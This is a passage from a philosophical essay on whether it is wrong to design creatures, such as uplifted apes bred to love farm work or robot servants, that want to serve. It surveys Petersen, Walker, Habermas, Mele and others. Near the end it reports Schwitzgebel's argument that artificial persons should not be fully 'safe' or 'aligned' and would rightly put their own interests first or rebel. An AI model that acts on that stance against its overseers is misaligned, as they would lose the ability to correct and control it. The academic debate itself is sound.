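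If the company had spent two more years improving its stem cells, it would have put them into a different embryo, and a different hybrid would have been born. A hybrid can object that a careless choice about its own embryo left it worse off, but to object to most decisions about the design of its kind, it needs one of the explanations that don't require it to be worse off.

### Blind chickens and the animal that wants to be eaten

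A creature may never miss an ability that its creators left out, although it will notice a condition such as arthritis. Hens in crowded sheds peck one another, sometimes badly, and blind hens seem to cope better, so a farmer might reduce suffering by breeding hens that cannot see. In *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, Thompson (2008) discusses this and other proposals to reduce animals' suffering by removing some of their capacities. Many people feel strongly that such changes would be wrong, but Thompson finds that attempts to turn this feeling into a coherent theory have suffered from fallacies and circular arguments. He adds that the puzzle doesn't depend on anything distinctive about humans.

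The non-identity problem is part of the difficulty. None of these hens loses her sight, because a farmer who bred sighted hens would have had different hens. Q doesn't help either. If a sighted hen's life in a crowded shed scores 20 out of 100 and a blind hen's scores 30, Q favours the blind hens, provided the number of hens is the same. Harman could say that breeding a hen to be blind harms her, but constant pecking harms a sighted hen too, and perhaps more.

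The best objection is that the farmer has left out an option: a sighted hen with plenty of space, which might score 60. The farmer rules this out because it costs money, then takes credit for the improvement from 20 to 30. This is a good objection to the farmer, but it doesn't fully solve Thompson's puzzle. If nobody will pay for more space, the blind hens still have better lives than the hens we would otherwise keep, and many people would still be repelled.

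It also doesn't apply to the more extreme proposal of breeding a bird with so little brain that it feels nothing. Such a bird wouldn't benefit from more space. If making one is wrong, the reason would have to be something about the farmer, such as a willingness to treat living things as mere material, since the bird would have no complaint.

Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote about farm and laboratory animals, proposed the rule that genetically engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock. In the 1980s, government researchers in Beltsville, Maryland, gave pigs a gene for human growth hormone. The pigs were leaner than ordinary ones, but many had arthritis, stomach ulcers and other illnesses, so they failed Rollin's test. The rule avoids the non-identity problem because we compare the engineered pig with ordinary pigs and don't have to ask what its own life would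 have been like otherwise.

The rule's weakness is that the parent stock may already be doing badly. Blind hens satisfy it if their sighted parents were miserable in the same shed. Rollin thought changing the shed would be better, but he didn't regard an animal's nature as sacred and accepted that changing the animal could be better than leaving it to suffer.

For the farm-work creature, we would also have to decide who the parent stock are. If they are chimpanzees, the company only has to keep its workers as well off as chimpanzees, but if they are the people whose stem cells it used, the workers should do about as well as people. Streiffer's moral baseline avoids this choice because it depends on the creature's new status and not on its ancestors.

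Douglas Adams imagined an animal that might pass Rollin's test and still disturb most of us. In his comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large cow-like creature introduces itself to diners as the main dish and recommends parts of its body. It has been bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so, and at the end of the scene it cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is horrified and asks for a salad, but another diner points out that eating this animal is better than eating one that doesn't want to be eaten.

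The other diner is right that it is better to eat this animal than an ordinary cow, if killing an animal is wrong only because the animal wants to live. The animal would not exist without its design, and it would gladly waive any right that the breeders had violated. But killing may also be wrong because of what the victim loses. An animal that can chat with strangers and take pride in its work could have years of conversation and friendship ahead of it, so it has an interest in going on living even though it doesn't want to. The breeders gave it more to lose than a cow has, but they also made it eager to die, so its eagerness is very poor evidence that dying is good for it.

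### What can a new species be deprived of?

To say that a creature lacks something it should have had, we need a standard, and we usually use what is normal for its species. We think a blind child lacks something because humans can normally see, but we don't think the same of a chicken that can't read. A new species has no earlier norm. If none of the company's workers has ever been able to form a friendship, being friendless is normal for their kind. The company could then remove any ability from all its workers and claim that none of them was deprived.

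The case of McMahan's superchimp suggests that the norm for a species is the wrong standard. Suppose that, after years with the mind of a ten-year-old child, the superchimp has a stroke that leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. It is now normal for its species, but it has obviously suffered a terrible misfortune.

The superchimp lost abilities it once had. It is harder to say when an individual is deprived of an ability it never had. If we count every ability it could have had, then once someone invents the treatment that produces superchimps, every untreated chimpanzee will be deprived, and so will every person whom some future treatment could have made cleverer. Petersen points out that if it is wrong to create a being with lower pleasures when we could have created one with higher pleasures, we might have to accept a duty of radical genetic enhancement. We may have such a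 duty, but few people believe we do.

A more promising standard is whether the creature has the abilities that the rest of its nature requires. A chimpanzee can't read, but none of its needs depend on reading. If a farm worker longs for company but can't tell faces apart, its design has given it a need and made that need very hard to satisfy. This standard doesn't depend on what is normal for the species, so it applies even to the first worker the company makes.

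Unfortunately, a designer can meet this standard by removing needs as well as by adding abilities. The company could help the worker to recognise faces, or it could remove the worker's longing for companionship. If it kept removing needs, it could end up with a worker whose few needs and few abilities matched perfectly.

We can object to that worker's design only by a standard that doesn't depend on what the creature wants, such as Steinbock's minimum. A list of things that make human lives good is a reasonable standard for these workers, though it would be arbitrary for a hen, because the company has given them minds that can talk, remember and understand a promise. Friendship is one of the main things that make such a mind worth having. A worker with these abilities who could not care about anyone would have a serious complaint against the company, even if it never felt lonely.

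## Would it have a right to preferences its creators chose?

Suppose the company gives its workers good health, friends and everything else that a mind like theirs needs, as well as the love of hoeing. If someone asks whether a worker has a right to this love, the question could mean any of four things:

- Does the worker have a right to have its preferences counted? If so, the company must consider how much the workers would miss hoeing before it buys a machine to do it.
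- Does it have a right to act on them? If so, nobody may lock up the hoes without a good reason.
- Does it have a right to form and revise them? If so, it must have a chance to try other things, and nobody may stop it from losing interest in hoeing.
- Does it have a right not to have someone else choose them? If so, the company wronged it by breeding it to love hoeing at all.

A being could have some of these rights without the others. For example, a man's parents may have pushed him so hard to play the violin as a boy that he can no longer picture life without it. We may think they were wrong to push him and still think he has every right to keep playing or to stop.

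### What rights are for

The answer to which of these rights a worker could have depends partly on what rights do for their holders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* describes two main theories. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If your neighbour promises to lend you a ladder, you can hold him to it or let him off. On the interest theory, a right protects something that is good for its holder. In Joseph Raz's version, a being has a right if some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason to hold that others have a duty.

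A baby can't release anyone from a duty, so the will theory implies that babies have no rights, not even a right not to be tortured. The farm-work creature could have rights on either theory, because it understands promises and could release someone from one.

| Possible right | Will theory | Interest theory |
|---|---|---|
| To have its preferences counted | Possible, but the worker could waive it | Likely, because ignoring what it wants usually makes its life worse |
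| To act on them | Possible, but the worker could waive it | Likely, except where acting on them would do it serious harm |
| To form and revise them | Possible, but the worker could waive it | Likely, even if the worker never wants to use it |
| Not to have someone else choose them | Hard to support, because the worker did not yet exist to allow or forbid the choice | Only where the choice is bad for the worker |

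A company that can design its workers to forgive anything can also design them to waive these rights. The will theory can't rule this out, because it lets holders give up any right they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against the theory, since some of our most important rights, such as the right not to be enslaved, seem to be ones we can't give up. Gopal Sreenivasan combines the two theories, holding that a right gives its holder as much control over another person's duty as serves the holder's interests. This suits a creature with the mind of a ten-year-old, because it could let a friend off a promise but could not sign away its chance to learn another trade.

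A worker would also need what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called an immunity. You have an immunity if someone else lacks the power to change your rights. The US Congress, for example, has no power to give citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. If a man hypnotises his aunt into giving him her house, most of us would say the house is still hers. Similarly, the company should not be able to cancel a worker's rights by designing the worker to be eager to waive them.

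The right not to have someone else choose one's preferences has the least support. Some philosophers, such as Stephen Darwall, think that a right gives its holder the authority to complain and perhaps to claim compensation. A worker could do either long after the company chose its preferences, but it would need grounds for complaint. If the breeders had paired the apes at random, a different ape would have been born, and it might have loved something worse. A worker that craved salt until its kidneys failed would have a strong complaint, but the complaint would be that the company chose a harmful desire when it could have chosen a harmless one.

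### "Their own purposes"

In 1999 a member of an internet mailing list asked whether it would be ethical to engineer sentient beings for particular tasks and profit from their work. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Is it ethical to create special purpose sentients?*, answered no, because such beings are entitled to serve "their own purposes, not yours and not evolution's". He thought that once such beings existed, their creators could profit from their labour but would have to do their best to free them. Michael Lorrey (1999) had earlier replied that it would be acceptable to engineer creatures that enjoy a task, as long as they were free to decide whether to spend their lives on it and did so only for their own benefit.

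It is hard to say what a being's own purposes are if other people or evolution gave it every desire it has. The farm worker got its love of hoeing from the company, its hunger from its ape ancestors, and its table manners from whoever raised it. If nothing from these sources counts as its own, it has no purposes of its own. Humans have the same problem, because we didn't choose to want food, sex or companionship either.

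The contrast with evolution suggests reading Yudkowsky's principle as allowing a creator to install a desire but not to keep the creature working for the creator's benefit. People have a sex drive because it led their ancestors to have children, but a couple who use contraception can have sex for purposes of their own, such as enjoyment. Similarly, a farm worker might love hoeing for the smell of the soil and the straight rows, and not care whether the company sells the crop. If it would be just as happy hoeing a garden of its own, its purpose is different from the company's. It would have no purpose of its own if it wanted only whatever the company wanted.

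The worker might also want to change its desires. Callard, in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why this is puzzling, adapting an argument from Galen Strawson. Suppose a worker comes to love drumming. If it does so because it already liked the rhythm of the hoe, it is only working out the consequences of what the company gave it. If the new love is unrelated to anything it valued before, the change merely happened to it.

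Callard answers that the values a person is trying to acquire can guide her before she fully has them. A worker might go to a friend's drumming class, find most of it boring, and keep going because it suspects there is something of value in drumming that it can't yet fully appreciate. So even a being that started with only installed desires could acquire others through its own efforts. But a right to revise its preferences would do little for it if the company kept it hoeing every evening and never let it try anything else.

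### Habermas on being designed

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) argues that when human parents design a child, they change how she can understand her own life. He starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. He thinks we must respect, above all, that a person directs her life by her own aspirations.

A father who wants his daughter to be a pianist has to let her know, and she can argue, sulk or refuse to practise. If he instead chooses her genes to suit his plan, he makes what Habermas calls a "one-sided and unchallengeable expectation". She can still object to him, but objecting won't change her genes. Once she learns that another person's intention has shaped her since before her birth, she can no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. The relationship is also permanently unequal, since she can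 never design him. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes Habermas's description of such a change to another person's identity as "asymmetrical and irrevocable".

Habermas is worried about what happens when a girl learns that someone designed part of her body, and his argument doesn't assume that genes determine what people do. He doesn't object to every intervention, because a doctor who prevents a disease can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree. By this standard, the company could remove a gene that causes arthritis but could not breed workers to love hoeing, because it would be choosing that love to suit itself.

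Habermas raises a doubt about his own argument. People got used to the idea that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and that they descend from other animals, so perhaps they could also learn that someone had designed their genes and say "so what?". He also accepts that a musical child may adopt her parents' plan as her own and work at it, in which case he sees no alienation.

The farm-work creature accepts the company's plan more completely than any child accepts a parent's. If accepting a plan is enough, the creature is less alienated than a reluctant pianist, and the company only has to make its workers enthusiastic. Habermas has a good answer to this, which is that a person's "yes" counts because she could have said "no". But then the main objection is that the company may have made workers who can't refuse, and a designer could avoid that objection by making workers who love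 hoeing but can give it up.

It is similarly unclear where the harm lies. Some people might feel crushed to discover they were designed, and others might feel proud. If the harm depends on how they feel, the company can avoid it by designing workers who don't mind. If it doesn't, Habermas has to explain what a worker lacks when it feels like the author of its life but isn't.

### The right to an open future

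The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg derives this from rights that children will have as adults. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a public pavement, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so later. Feinberg calls such rights "rights-in-trust" because adults must save them for the child. A young worker might have a similar right not to have other kinds of life closed off before it is old enough to choose.

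Millum thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading. Doing so would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk, because the baby already has a right not to be mutilated. The baby also loses a whole capacity, and we can infer little from that about how many options a child should have. A right to own property, for instance, doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house.

Millum also rejects the inference that parents have a duty to a child today because she will be autonomous as an adult. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now. If Amitabh refused to lend Bailu his pen yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but says yes today, she may take it. Anyone who argues from future autonomy therefore needs another reason why a choice the child will make in twenty years should restrict her parents now.

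It is also unclear how open the future must be. If a child has a right to every option that could be kept open, her parents violate it whenever they choose violin lessons over football. If she has a right only to develop the capacity to choose, the right is plausible but settles very few disputes. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg want something in between, a reasonable range of options, but Millum finds nothing in Feinberg's argument to determine which options belong in it. According to the abstract of *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, people often invoke the right against cloning and genetic engineering, but there is much dispute about how these would threaten it.

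Extending the right to a new species creates further problems. The right would have to belong to each member, since a species does not have one life to choose. Feinberg thought education should help a child choose the life that best suits his "native endowment". Parents do not choose an ordinary child's endowment, but the company chose its workers' endowment. If it made workers suited only to hoeing, a school that taught them nothing else would be giving them the education Feinberg recommends.

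Feinberg's right also depends on what the child will be able to do as an adult. A worker whose mind never develops beyond that of a ten-year-old may never acquire some adult rights, such as the right to sign a binding contract, so nobody has to save those rights for it. The company could therefore reduce what it owed its young workers by designing them to become less capable adults, which makes the right a poor guide to design. The right is more useful once a worker exists. If young workers could learn to read, cook and build, a company that taught them only to hoe would waste capacities they have.

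### Is being designed different from being raised?

Habermas and Feinberg both want to protect children from other people's plans, but nobody grows up without influences they didn't choose. Steve Petersen uses this to defend making artificial people who want to serve. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), a blog post by John Danaher, sets out his argument roughly like this:

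1. If there is no important difference between conceiving and raising a person and designing one, we can't object to a designed person just because somebody designed them.
2. There is no important difference. Evolution has in effect programmed all of us, and parents deliberately try to shape their children's faith, careers and tastes.
3. So we can't object to a designed person just because somebody designed them.

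The Polish philosopher Maciej Musiał rejects the second step. Following Habermas, he argues that deliberate selection is different in two ways, one of which concerns autonomy. Children can usually talk back when parents press their expectations on them, but a designer's expectations are in place before the child can say anything. A short man may dislike his height whatever its origin, but he is living up to someone's wishes only if his parents chose it rather than leaving it to chance.

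The other difference concerns equality. A designed person knows that someone else decided what she is like, and that this isn't true of other people. Even if God designed all of us, we would still be equal to one another, but the farm workers would live among people whom no company had designed. They might feel inferior, or others might treat them as inferior.

This second worry is realistic, but it is mainly about how people would behave. Slaveholders treated millions of people as inferior without having designed them. A community could treat a designed worker as an equal, and the worker has a right to that treatment whatever its origin.

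Danaher's main reply concerns autonomy. He argues that desires I got from evolution and culture, through a long chain of causes that nobody can trace, are no more mine than desires given to me by a person I could name. He accepts that creating a person who really wants to do your ironing would be troubling, but he thinks this is because the designer has a very specific end in mind. Designing a person to have more imagination, foresight and ability to learn would increase that person's autonomy.

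Danaher adds that people who can design a mind can probably also redesign one, so a person who disliked her purpose could have it changed. This would help a worker that came to hate hoeing, but it would do little for one that loved hoeing too much to ask for the change, or one whose employer owned the only clinic that could make it.

Bales, who opposes creating willing servants on other grounds, also doubts that deliberately choosing a being's goals is enough to impair its autonomy. He doubts, for example, that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suspects that creators can preserve a being's autonomy if they choose its goals for the sake of its flourishing and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. This does little to defend the company, which did not choose the love of hoeing for the workers' sake.

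### Ann, Beth and desires nobody can shed

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a case where the origin of a desire seems to matter a lot. As Bales describes it, Ann is a very hard-working graduate student, while Beth works less but is thriving in her own way. The dean of their department can't stand this, so he hypnotises Beth and makes her Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect.

Beth now loves the same work, and she can reflect on her desires exactly as well as Ann can. If autonomy depended only on the ability to reflect, they would be equally autonomous. Most people think Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, or is much less so. The only relevant difference between them is how they came to be this way.

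Mele explains this by distinguishing causing a desire from compelling someone to have it. A friend who persuaded Beth to work harder would have caused her new desire, but she could have weighed his reasons and rejected them. Hypnosis bypasses her capacity to control her own mind. It also leaves her with a desire she is psychologically unable to give up or weaken, which Mele calls "unsheddable".

Unlike Beth, who had a life she liked until the dean took it from her, the farm worker had no earlier preferences for the company to take. Mele says little about beings whose creators give them desires from the start, but Bales reads him as holding that these desires are compelled if the being is practically unable to shed them.

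Whether someone can shed a desire depends on its strength and on what else they want. A heavy smoker may crave cigarettes all day, but he also wants to see his daughter grow up, and he can use that desire to resist the craving. A worker that cared only about hoeing would have no other desire to help it resist the urge to hoe, even if that urge were mild.

Humans are probably born with some unsheddable desires, such as for food and warmth. On Mele's theory, these needn't stop us from being autonomous, because we have many other desires that we can give up or that we acquired in the right way. A desire can also become unsheddable in the right way. A woman who has grown to love her son over thirty years may be unable to stop loving him, but the love is fully hers because it grew out of her own life with him.

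We don't know whether the farm-work creature can shed its love of hoeing. It becomes restless after a day without hoeing, but so do many runners who miss a run. It has never asked to leave, but that doesn't show that it couldn't want to. A better test would be to let some workers spend a year building sheds with their friends, with a hoe always available, and see whether the urge faded. We could also see how a worker responded when a doctor told it that hoeing was ruining its hands. If the desire never weakened, whatever else the worker learned or came to love, Mele's theory would imply that the company had compelled the worker to have it. If the desire weakened in some workers, the company would have given them only a strong taste for hoeing, as a fisherman might give his daughter a taste for the sea.

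### The zygote argument

Mele later devised another case, without the hypnosis or the unsheddable desires. It is set in a world where earlier events completely determine later ones. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows everything about the world, so she works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a man who would bring the event about, and builds it atom by atom in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act is best, and does what Diana planned.

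Mele's zygote argument goes like this:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely.
2. There is no relevant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way anyone else's does in a world like this.
3. So nobody in such a world acts freely.

The argument challenges people who think we can act freely even if earlier events determine everything we do, because they have to reject one of its first two steps. Musiał's view would give them a reason to reject the second, since Diana selected Ernie's nature on purpose. Anyone who accepts the "no difference" argument and thinks that ordinary people are free has to reject the first.

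Comparing Ernie with another man, Bert, makes it easier to decide between these answers. Suppose Bert's zygote is identical to Ernie's, but his parents conceived it in the ordinary way, and he then goes through exactly what Ernie goes through. Bert will have the same doubts, consider the same reasons and make the same decisions, and he will be just as able to change his mind when he hears a good objection. It is very hard to see how Diana's intentions before Ernie existed could make Ernie worse than Bert at governing his own life.

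If this is right, deliberate selection does not by itself make a creature less autonomous, though we may still learn something about the designer from it. Diana used Ernie to get what she wanted, whereas nobody used Bert. Ernie could resent being used without concluding that his decisions are not his own.

Beth's history still matters, because the dean bypassed a mind she already had. Diana gave Ernie the only mind he ever had, and it was a good one. When a being already exists, it matters how it acquires a new desire, but when it is just being created, what the desire lets it do afterwards matters more.

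The ability to reflect has little value if the designer has also fixed the result. The company could let each worker ask itself whether it should go on hoeing, but make it feel certain that it should every time it asks. Such a worker would reflect on its love of hoeing and approve of it, as Ernie might approve of one of his own desires. But no reason could ever lead it to a different answer, so it would have no more control over its life than a worker that never asks. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that designed minds should be left open to new values, and this example shows why that openness has to include the judgements a being uses to assess its desires.

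Suppose instead that a worker's reflection could go either way. It spends two years as a carpenter, enjoys some of it, and then goes back to the fields because it prefers them. Its love of hoeing would then be its own, much as a farmer's daughter's love of farming is hers if she tries the city and comes home. She didn't choose to grow up on a farm either. If the worker decided to stay a carpenter, the company would have no more right to keep it in the fields than the father would have to keep his daughter on the farm.

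## Is it wrong to make a creature that is happy to serve?

A worker that has tried carpentry and returned to the fields has compared two kinds of life, but people who want designed servants usually want ones that would never think of doing so. In 1974 the American ethicist Joseph Fletcher suggested making part-human workers, which he called "parahumans", for dangerous jobs. Ronald Bailey reports in Reason that the political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears biotechnologists could create slave chimpanzees with the intelligence of a ten-year-old boy. Even Dvorsky, who thinks uplift is a duty, accepts that someone could design animals for manual labour or sex work that were oblivious to how demeaning or hazardous it was, and he calls the prospect of such happy slaves "a repugnant possibility".

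Bailey imagines an uplifted animal that gets an addictive jolt of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, whenever it carries out a human command. He thinks we would call a human built with the same circuit diminished, because the designer had deliberately limited her capacity to govern herself. But he also wonders whether dopamine already controls us all.

He has two objections to making the animal. First, he wouldn't want to be a happy slave, so he assumes that nobody else would, including an uplifted animal. But his own preference doesn't show what others would want, just as a man's hatred of dancing doesn't show that nobody wants to dance. Second, he thinks that dependence on happy slaves would corrupt a society, as in *The Planet of the Apes*, where humans rely on their ape servants until their own minds decay. But people could also become helpless by relying on machines that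 feel nothing, so this objection doesn't explain how making the animal would wrong the animal.

Most of the careful argument about whether it is wrong to make a being that is happy to serve is about artificial persons. Much of it also applies to animals, because it concerns what a being wants and who made it want that, not what it is made of. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build a person from metal and plastic or grow one from human-like DNA in an artificial womb, with almost any set of inborn desires. He argues that the material makes no moral difference, so if we may make a robot with certain desires, we may also make a flesh-and-blood person with the same desires.

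### Petersen's intelligent retriever

In his 2007 article, Petersen defends what he calls engineered robot servitude, which is building and employing non-human persons designed to want to do tasks that humans find unpleasant or inconvenient. He agrees that it is wrong to enslave any person, whatever they are made of. But he thinks someone is a slave only if they work against their will, so a person who longs to do the laundry is not a slave for doing it.

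Petersen's main example is a dog. Breeders have given retrievers an obvious joy in fetching, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to throw a stick for one. If anything, it would be unkind never to throw one. Petersen then supposes that we could make a retriever much more intelligent without changing its desires. It would fetch more resourcefully, but he doesn't see why it would now be wrong to have it fetch. A human would find such a life unfulfilling, but only because humans have no inborn desire to fetch things for its own sake.

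This example relies on a common view in the philosophy of mind that intelligence is roughly the ability to adapt in pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are. If so, a robot could be as clever as we are and find the smell of clean laundry as rewarding as we find sex. Petersen admits that this seems arbitrary, but he thinks it is no more arbitrary than the human fondness for tea.

The farm-work creature closely resembles the intelligent retriever, since the company first bred apes to love a task and then made them more intelligent. Petersen assumes that the dog's desires stay fixed while its mind grows, which may not be possible. A retriever with a person's mind would know that other people spend their days differently, that it will grow old, and that its owner throws the stick only when he feels like it. It might still love fetching, but it would probably want other things too. Its owner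 would then have to decide what to do when it wanted one of them more than fetching.

### What Kant, Aristotle and Mill would say

The usual objection to Petersen is that if we may design robots to serve, we may also design humans to serve. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state breeds and conditions a caste called Deltas for menial work, and most readers are appalled. Petersen also feels that engineering humans this way would be wrong, but he argues that the main ethical theories either can't explain why or explain it in a way that doesn't apply to robots.

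Petersen answers Kantians with a dilemma about whether a person designed to love laundry is capable of autonomy. If it is, we respect its autonomy by letting it do laundry and would violate that autonomy by interfering. If it isn't, then on Kant's view we can no more wrong it than wrong a washing machine. Kant did condemn a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work, but only on the grounds that cruelty to animals makes people harder towards one another. Petersen replies that letting a creature do what it loves isn't cruel.

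A Kantian can also object that the servant is used merely as a means to someone else's ends. According to an essay in Epoché Magazine (2024), every person has an absolute right not to be used in this way, and anyone who creates a person only to serve violates that right. Petersen points out that we use a shopkeeper as a means whenever we buy something, and that this is acceptable because we respect her ends too. By the same reasoning, we respect the laundry robot's ends when we give it laundry to do, because its end is clean laundry.

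But the company chooses its workers' ends to match its own, whereas customers don't decide what a shopkeeper wants. The company could therefore pass Petersen's test by installing almost any harmless desire. A better test is whether it would still respect a worker's ends if those ends stopped being useful to it. If it would help a worker that had come to prefer carpentry, it treats that worker as more than a means.

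Aristotelians can say that humans have a characteristic function, so a human designed to love drudgery can't live well as a human. Petersen thinks this would explain what is wrong with making the Deltas. But a robot has no nature apart from its design, so it would live well by doing whatever it was designed to do. The company chose the farm-work creature's love of hoeing, but the creature also has an ape's body and a largely human brain, and both apes and humans need company, play and a chance to explore. If its life on the farm left these needs unmet, an Aristotelian would have an objection that doesn't apply to the robot.

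Petersen is a utilitarian, and he thinks the most important objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that pleasures of the intellect, feelings and imagination are worth more than those of mere sensation. On this objection, the laundry lover is only what Mill called a "fool satisfied". Petersen gives several replies:

- Some servants would have fulfilling work. A robot could love looking after children, painting or proving theorems.
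- A servant could enjoy both kinds of pleasure. After a long bout of washing it might turn to Shakespeare, much as people do once they have eaten.
- Mill thought that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. A laundry lover might see a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer laundry.

If the laundry lover's life is less worthwhile than a sculptor's, Petersen accepts that it would probably be wrong to make the laundry lover instead of the sculptor. But we could make both, and then the laundry lover would add one more good life. If falling short of the best made a life wrong to add, he says, we should try to prevent the birth of dolphins, which are capable of only the lowest pleasures.

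The dolphin example shows that creating a modest life can be acceptable, but not that creators may choose a modest design for any reason. A dolphin doesn't limit what her calf can enjoy in order to get cheap labour. Kavka's slave child also had a life worth living, so a life can be worth adding even when its creators act wrongly in adding it.

Petersen's defence has conditions that would cost the company a lot. He thinks nobody may own a person, and that a servant who loses interest in its task must be free to leave. If people stopped wearing clothes, we would have to give the laundry lovers clothes dirtied just for them to wash. By the same reasoning, a company that bought a weeding machine would still have to provide weeding for its workers. He also thinks it is wrong to design a person to crave tasks that are dangerous for it. A robot might safely do work that would kill a human, but a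 creature of flesh and blood usually couldn't, so Petersen would accept Fletcher's parahumans only if they didn't crave work that could hurt them.

### Walker and the contented slave

The philosopher Mark Walker reached the opposite conclusion in 2006. He imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, designed to be satisfied only when looking after your children. Once activated, it hurries to your house and begs for the job. Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, quotes Walker's verdict that the nanny is a slave to its desire, however happy it is. In Walker's view, its makers have taken away its ability to choose and carry out its own life plan.

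Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were happy. Petersen quotes an 1848 reply from *The North Star*, Frederick Douglass's newspaper, which argued that if slaves really were contented, their contentment alone would condemn slavery, because it would show how far slavery had crushed their minds and higher natures. The same could be true of a designed servant's contentment. Bales suggests that making a servant happy about its position might even be a further harm, since happiness is the wrong response to a loss of autonomy.

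But *The North Star* was describing people who had lost their freedom, their earnings and their families. The nanny has lost nothing, because it never wanted any other life. Petersen agrees that it would be a slave if somebody owned it. If nobody does, and it may do whatever it wants within the same limits as human adults, he doesn't see what freedom it lacks. It will very probably choose to be a nanny, but people will very probably choose to eat, and we don't conclude from this that they lack autonomy.

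Walker also considered the reply that the nanny would rather exist than not. If your only choice is between one punch in the face and two, he wrote, you will choose one, but you should first check whether you can avoid both. Petersen finds this comparison unfair because the nanny's life is good. He thinks the nanny's existence is more like getting one kiss when you might have had two, except that the second kiss would have gone to someone else.

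Petersen is right that a happy nanny has little reason to regret existing. But once Jack and Jill grow up and leave home, the nanny will never be satisfied again. Petersen himself says it would be at least "a bit shady" to design a robot that could be happy only with one particular person. He adds that a robot would be worse off if its designer made it feel pain whenever it went too long without its task. The farm-work creature's restlessness after a day without hoeing may be a mild version of the same fault.

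### Manipulative makers

Petersen spends only a few sentences on the claim that a virtuous person wouldn't design a servant. He says that anyone who calls the design vicious still has to explain why. Bartek Chomanski tries to do so in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023). He finds Petersen's argument that the servants are not harmed "quite convincing", so he objects to the conduct of their makers instead. He thinks the makers show the vice of manipulativeness, which is roughly being too ready to arrange other people's choices so that they do what one wants.

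In one of Chomanski's examples, a student arrives at university with no idea what career she wants. A professor sees that she could develop his theories better than he can. Over time he gives her a love of philosophy, a willingness to work long hours and a high tolerance for turgid prose. He then steers her towards graduate school and keeps quiet about other careers that would suit her just as well. He hasn't overridden any of her values, because she had none that bore on her career. Chomanski still thinks the professor has done something clearly wrong.

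Most people would probably agree, but the professor also misleads someone who trusts him. Suppose instead that a mother teaches her son the violin because she wants someone to play duets with. She is shaping his desires partly for her own benefit, but this seems harmless if she would let him quit. Similarly, the charge of manipulation is strongest when a maker leaves a creature hardly any chance of choosing differently. It is hard to say how much influence is too much, but a company whose design led 99 out of 100 workers to choose the fields would be steering them far more than one whose design led 60 to do so.

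The objection also explains why we might think badly of the company that made the worker, but not what the worker has a right to complain about.

### Schwitzgebel and Garza on self-respect

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is an "Artificial Friend" who lives entirely for Josie, a disabled girl, and would gladly die to make Josie's life slightly better. She ends up in a junkyard, where she serenely remembers her years of service. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) admits that Klara's existence makes nobody unhappy, but he still calls creating such a being an atrocity. Klara is clever enough to understand that she matters as much as Josie, but her makers did not give her the emotional capacity to value herself that much.

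Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed a rule, the Self-Respect Design Policy, that an artificial being who deserves as much moral consideration as a human should be designed to appreciate its own value appropriately. There is no obvious reason to limit the rule to artificial beings. Douglas Adams's talking animal, bred to want to be eaten, would break it, because the animal doesn't see that its life is worth more than a rich diner's steak.

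The first of Schwitzgebel's three arguments for the importance of self-respect appeals to intuition. He asks us to imagine a being that doesn't recognise its own worth, and then the same being recognising it. He thinks this change makes the world better even if it has no further effects, but he accepts that the argument has no force for anyone who disagrees.

Almost everyone believes that we should recognise the worth of other people, and his second argument is that it would be odd to make an exception for oneself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and think that they all deserve respect. If you then notice that one of them is you, it would be strange to decide that you are the only passenger who doesn't deserve it.

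The third argument is that most of the main ethical traditions, including those of Kant, Aristotle and the major monotheistic religions, already value self-respect. The exception is classical utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants, and accepts that they will disagree.

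The mirror example is the most convincing of these, but it doesn't show that every servant lacks self-respect. A nurse can believe that her life matters as much as anyone's and still spend most of it looking after other people. Petersen makes a similar point by comparing artificial servants to human employees. He thinks that if a man can reasonably decide that he likes washing dishes, an artificial person could too.

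Schwitzgebel accepts that many people serve others without losing self-respect. He describes a man who has cleaned up after students in his university's cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s, and who has never wanted a more prestigious job. The man has to follow reasonable instructions, but he stays because the job is good for him. Klara, by contrast, considers whether her life is good for her only as a way of being useful to Josie.

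Schwitzgebel concludes that artificial persons should be neither fully "safe" (certain never to act against human interests) nor fully "aligned" (with goals that match ours). He takes the dangers of powerful artificial intelligence seriously, but he thinks that anyone with self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, and will rebel if oppressed badly enough. On this view, the farm company should not make workers it knows would never strike.

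### Bales on willing servitude

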